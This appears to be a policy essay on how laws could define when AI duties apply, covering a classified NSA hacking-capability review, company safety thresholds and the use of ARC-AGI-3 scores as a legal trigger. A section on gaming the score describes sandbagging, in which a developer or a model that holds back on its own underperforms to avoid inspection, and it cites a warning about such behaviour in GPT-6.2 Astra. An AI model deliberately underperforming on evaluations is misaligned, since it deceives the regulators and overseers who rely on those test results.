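A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The process is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence.

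This trigger fits the danger it is meant to address far better than a FLOP count does, because it can cover a small distilled model that is good at hacking and exclude a huge model that is bad at it. But it doesn't cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if that model is mediocre at hacking. A review timed to release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it.

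Agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

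There is a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because a published hacking test could show attackers what to practise and let developers train a model to score just below the limit. De Mooy accepts that parts of the process should stay classified but wants the government to publish the kinds of ability that count and the standard of evidence. Export controls have for decades set public limits on things like the length of encryption keys while keeping the methods of assessment secret, whereas AI developers cannot look up the limit and have to ask the NSA.

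In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) complains that it is still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is a "de facto" licensing system. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and released it widely only after officials had approved.

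These events gave every developer a good reason to cooperate, but they do not prove that the framework is a licence. Commerce used a separate legal power against Anthropic, and both episodes took place before the framework was finished. De Mooy notes that the order cannot itself compel a company to hand over a model, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The threshold's practical force therefore depends on what companies think will happen if they refuse, which the order does not specify.

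The framework also treats models differently depending on how developers release them. Axios reports that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models, which anyone can download, after their release. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and their developers have no interest in pleasing the US government. So an open model could be well above the hacking threshold without triggering any action under the framework, even though no one can recall it once people have copied it.

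The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director's power both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, so that no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the AI developers whose models they would assess, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find technical errors, but less well placed to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong.

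### The companies' own thresholds

Leading AI companies had adopted capability thresholds before the US government did. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level in hacking if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for similar dangers and for harmful manipulation. The company tests models at intervals to get some warning before they reach one of these levels.

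None of these thresholds requires AGI, and a company can act on one without being sure that a model has crossed it. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter security and misuse protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. To avoid the duty, Anthropic would in effect have had to show that the model was safe enough. The EU's presumption works in a similar way. Both avoid the delay that would follow if a duty began only after everyone agreed that a model had crossed the threshold.

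The companies' thresholds are public, unlike the NSA's, so outsiders can argue about whether a model has passed them. But each company writes its own, runs or commissions the tests, decides the result and can revise the text. OpenAI's 2025 version also allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, though the requirements would be most useful during such a race. SB 53 limits this freedom slightly by requiring large developers that meet its compute and revenue criteria to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks and comply with their own plans, or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. California thus uses numbers that are hard to dispute to decide who must act, and leaves the more difficult judgements about danger to the companies.

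### Renaming AI "Super Intelligence"

Executive Order 14434, which Trump issued on 29 September 2026, mostly changed what the US government calls AI (White House, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) explains that agencies must replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in new official documents wherever the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are.

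For now, the new term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". That definition includes spam filters, but OpenAI's Altman and Brockman use almost the same word for AI far more capable than people. A company and an official could now agree to regulate superintelligence while meaning entirely different systems.

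The definition may change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one. That period ended on 28 November, and it is unclear whether Kratsios delivered a draft. The order asks for recommendations and proposed legislation, which the White House could receive without publishing. Only Congress can change the statute.

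If Congress adopted a new definition, the effects would depend on how much it differed from the old one. Wiley expects any changes to affect the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, the CHIPS and Science Act, and the laws that authorise federal work on AI standards and research. A broad definition might change little besides the name, but one limited to systems that outperform people could exclude ordinary machine-learning research from programmes that now fund it.

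Other documents use the existing definition by citing its section number, as Trump's January 2025 AI order does (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). If Congress changed the definition, the change might not apply to them automatically. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the US Supreme Court explained that a statute citing a specific section of another normally adopts the wording in force when the citing statute was enacted, without later amendments. Congress would therefore have to update many of the cross-references itself, or the same term could have two meanings in federal law. The NSA's reviews would continue either way, because a model's hacking score determines whether they cover it, regardless of what the government calls it.

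## Could tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI serve as a legal trigger?

Thresholds based on compute or hacking ability let officials avoid measuring general intelligence. François Chollet thinks it can be measured, and the ARC-AGI tests he began in 2019 are the best-known attempt. If he is right, a law could refer to general intelligence and use a puzzle score to measure it.

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new task differs from that practice. If two people with the same background play a new card game equally well, but one learned it in ten hands and the other in ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

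In 2024, Chollet co-founded the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests. The foundation's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects definitions of AGI based on economically valuable work, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" skill at any task. It defines AGI as a system that learns as efficiently as people do. Chollet also set out a practical criterion in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

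### How the puzzles work

ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) are sets of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the "before" grids might contain several green outlines, some closed and some with a gap. In the "after" grids, yellow fills the closed outlines and the rest stay empty. Anyone who knows what "inside" means can solve this without instructions. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

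ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, consists of small video games instead. At each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the scoring rule for each level, which compares the AI's number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

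With a baseline of 10 actions, an AI scores 25% if it takes 20 actions and 1% if it takes 100. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished every level. People can therefore solve 100% of the games in the sense that somebody solved each one, but a typical person might not. The baseline is roughly the median among those who finished a level, so it excludes everyone who failed. A law that used it to define "human-level" would set the standard somewhat above the average person's performance.

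### Two possible triggers

A law could start the duty when an AI reaches a set score on one version of the test, say 85% on ARC-AGI-3. Or it could adopt Chollet's criterion and start the duty only when nobody can devise another task that is easy for people and hard for AI. OpenAI's o3 model shows how these rules can give different results. In December 2024, an early version of o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using a huge amount of computing, which would have met an 85% rule. The duty would not have begun under Chollet's criterion, because his team could still devise such tasks. The team published ARC-AGI-2 three months later, and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* treats the released model's result as evidence against AGI arriving very soon.

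None of the laws and company frameworks described so far contains either trigger, so the idea has to be tested on past scores. It isn't far-fetched, though, since ARC Prize says its data guide industry decisions about research, safety and policy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all included ARC-AGI scores in their model documentation in 2025.

### What an 85% rule would have done

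The foundation's grand prize required a score of 85% in 2024 and 2025. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the highest score among leading models was 0.5%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) suggested that the test could provide an early warning, and reported Chollet's view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. Scores soon rose rapidly, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reaching 30% in July and GPT-6 Astra scoring either 62.7% or 99.9% in September.

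Astra had two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model can use and remember. The standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The provider adapter uses features that the model's developer designed, which let Astra keep its hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7%.

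| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

If the models were tested with the adapter, an 85% rule would have taken effect on 3 September and covered all four. Without the adapter, none of them would have triggered it by early December. Fable 5.2 also beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but loses to it with the adapter. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the lower standard score for Fable, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives the higher one. ARC Prize's *Results* reports the 97.7% without naming the harness, which is presumably the adapter.

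There is a serious argument for each harness. In July, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve longstanding problems in mathematics yet did badly on puzzle games, and blamed a harness that made the model forget its reasoning. At the launch, Chollet argued that people manage without special help and a real AGI should too, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. He later told both OpenAI's critics and its supporters that different settings were acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

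A scientist can report both scores, but a law has to pick one. For a safety rule, the score with the adapter seems the better choice, because customers and attackers will run a model with whatever software makes it most capable. But then it is hard to decide which harnesses should count. Nvidia built a harness that took Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 99% on the public games for two Anthropic models released before Astra. If the law counted any harness, a model could cross the threshold months after its release because someone else wrote better software for it.

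### What the test has in its favour

ARC Prize has published 25 of its 135 games. It keeps 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its competition, so a company cannot pick the tasks that suit its model. It also measured people's performance before any leading model did well, which makes it harder to move the standard later. Because the games avoid language and cultural knowledge, a developer cannot pass simply by training on more text. In the psychometric definition of AGI, by contrast, general knowledge counts for a tenth of the score.

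ARC Prize, which wrote the test, is also independent of the AI laboratories. Its staff must stay out of decisions about any laboratory in which they have an interest, and three academics review its methods. It does take money from the industry, and in November 2025 it announced that five AI laboratories were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3. It discloses its donors and denies them access to the hidden games. A government that wanted the tests to be more independent of the industry could easily pay for them, since ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each.

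However, a regulator would need to tighten some of the rules. ARC Prize relies on a single run instead of averaging several, so a model close to 85% could score above or below that mark by chance. ARC Prize also chooses which models to test. Its results list no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, so a rule that depended on those results could not have covered either model.

### If a pass doesn't prove AGI

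ARC Prize warned at the launch that a top score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it kept that position when Astra achieved a top score. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) agrees that the result is impressive but expects many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world.

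A test can still serve as a legal trigger without proving anything about AGI. Lawmakers could require an inspection of any model that scores 85%, whatever people call it. But this test was attractive because it measured general intelligence. If the law treats a high score only as a reason for concern, officials should ask whether another test gives better warning of trouble.

### Gaming the score in both directions

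A model can write new puzzles in the style of the test, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the practice puzzles cover so many of the possibilities that the hidden test puzzles are no longer really new. The foundation believes this happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used the tests' number code for colours in its reasoning although nobody had mentioned the code or the test.

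ARC-AGI-3's designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, and they compare scores on the two sets for signs that a model has seen too much of the public material. The comparison is hard to interpret because the foundation's April report describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, while its testing policy describes them as harder than the set it uses for commercial models. Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of the rise in scores from under 1% to nearly 100% came from practice on similar games.

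If passing brings inspections rather than a reward, the greater worry is that a company will make its model look worse than it is. This could be as simple as changing a setting. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort and 17.5% at low effort.

Regulators could require testing at maximum effort, but it would be harder to detect a model whose developer had trained it to play badly, or one that held back of its own accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns users of GPT-6.2 Astra about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), though not on ARC-AGI in particular. Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it on the public games and notice if its official score was suspiciously low. Before release, the regulator would have to rely on its own tests.

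The results could also come too late for a duty that applies before release, since ARC Prize's policy allows it to publish up to 30 days afterward. A law could require earlier testing, which is practical because ARC Prize had Astra's results ready on launch day. Testing during training would give more notice, but perhaps not much, because OpenAI's best score on the standard harness rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% eight weeks later.

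### When people run out of tasks

Chollet's criterion avoids some of these problems, because a company that trains its model on one set of puzzles will still be tested on the next. ARC Prize expects to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. In the meantime, models with provider adapters have essentially beaten every puzzle in the series. Someone applying the criterion in October 2026 would have had to decide whether people could no longer devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI, or whether ARC Prize, a small nonprofit, was still working on its next set.

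A waiting period would help. For example, the criterion could count as met if nobody produces a valid new task for a year. But the duty would then start at least a year after AI had caught up, and progress has been fast. Models took about five years to master ARC-AGI-1, less than 18 months to pass 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and under six months to reach 99% on ARC-AGI-3 with an adapter. A shorter wait would make false alarms more likely, because new tasks can take a lot of work to build. ARC-AGI-3 required a studio of game designers.

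Instead of relying on one team, the government could also pay anyone who submits a task that ordinary people can do and leading models can't. If a long time then passed without a valid submission, that would be stronger evidence that no such tasks remain. Someone would still have to decide which tasks count. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, which people often do without effort. This seems to be a good example of a task that is easy for people and hard for AI, but it is harder to score than a puzzle. Folding laundry raises a different question, since a model might fail only because it lacks good robotic hands.

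The plans for ARC-AGI-4 make the criterion harder to apply. The foundation wants the new test to cover what it calls the invention gap, meaning tasks that require new ideas. Many people would find such tasks difficult. The criterion still works if the designers can create tasks that require only small inventions most people can manage. Otherwise, the test may be hard for AI only because it is hard for everyone, which would be evidence under Chollet's criterion that AGI had arrived.

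### A weak link to danger

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at hacking. ARC-AGI-3 was then two weeks old, and top models were scoring below 1% on it. Mythos was not included in the launch scores and might have scored higher, but the first verified score above 85% came five months later, and only with an adapter. A legal trigger set at 85% would therefore not have helped with Mythos.

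*ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's own paper, argues that today's models can automate work in any field that their training covers well and where a computer can check the answer exactly. Hacking fits both conditions, because models are trained on enormous amounts of code and a break-in either works or fails. A model can therefore become dangerously good at hacking without being good at learning unfamiliar games.

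The rule would also apply to harmless systems. Four teams in ARC Prize's 2026 competition passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the best with 91.25%, using open-source programs that run offline. Nobody has suggested that these programs are dangerous. A law could exclude programs built specially for the test, as ARC Prize does on its official leaderboard, but officials would then have to judge what a developer built a program for.

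Chollet's supporters can reasonably argue that a system that learns any new skill as quickly as a person could also learn dangerous skills that no regulator has thought to test for. That is a reason to monitor scores on these tasks, but doing so offers little protection against dangers that arise before a system can learn that quickly.

### Several measures at once

No single score seems sufficient to trigger a legal duty, so a trigger might combine several. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) starts from the psychometric definition and makes two changes. It gives more weight to abilities that matter more to general intelligence in people, so reasoning gets 14% and speed 6%, instead of 10% each. To test whether abilities last, it also proposes separate measures of whether a model's pattern of strengths holds when conditions change, whether the model retains what someone teaches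 it, and whether it corrects its own mistakes.

Reynolds objects that equal weights are too forgiving of a model with no lasting memory, but his own weights, which he calls illustrative, give memory storage only 7%. They raise GPT-5's total from 57% to about 64%, although it scored zero on storage. His measure of retained learning is meant to expose that weakness, so a law that used his weights without that measure would be even more forgiving of such a model than one that used equal weights.

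The first of the lasting-ability measures has a gap as well. It compares the ten scores before and after a change in conditions, using their average correlation, r:

profile stability = (1 + r) ÷ 2

A correlation of 0.6 gives a stability of 0.8. But correlation depends on the pattern of the scores, not their level. A model whose ten scores all halved under new conditions would still get a stability of 1, so a regulator would have to look at the scores themselves too.

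Lawmakers would then have to choose a cut-off for each measure and decide how many a model must pass to trigger the law. A rule that required all of them would be hard to trigger by accident but would have missed Mythos if the list included general learning. A rule that required any one of them would have caught Mythos only if the list included hacking, in which case the hacking test alone would have been enough.
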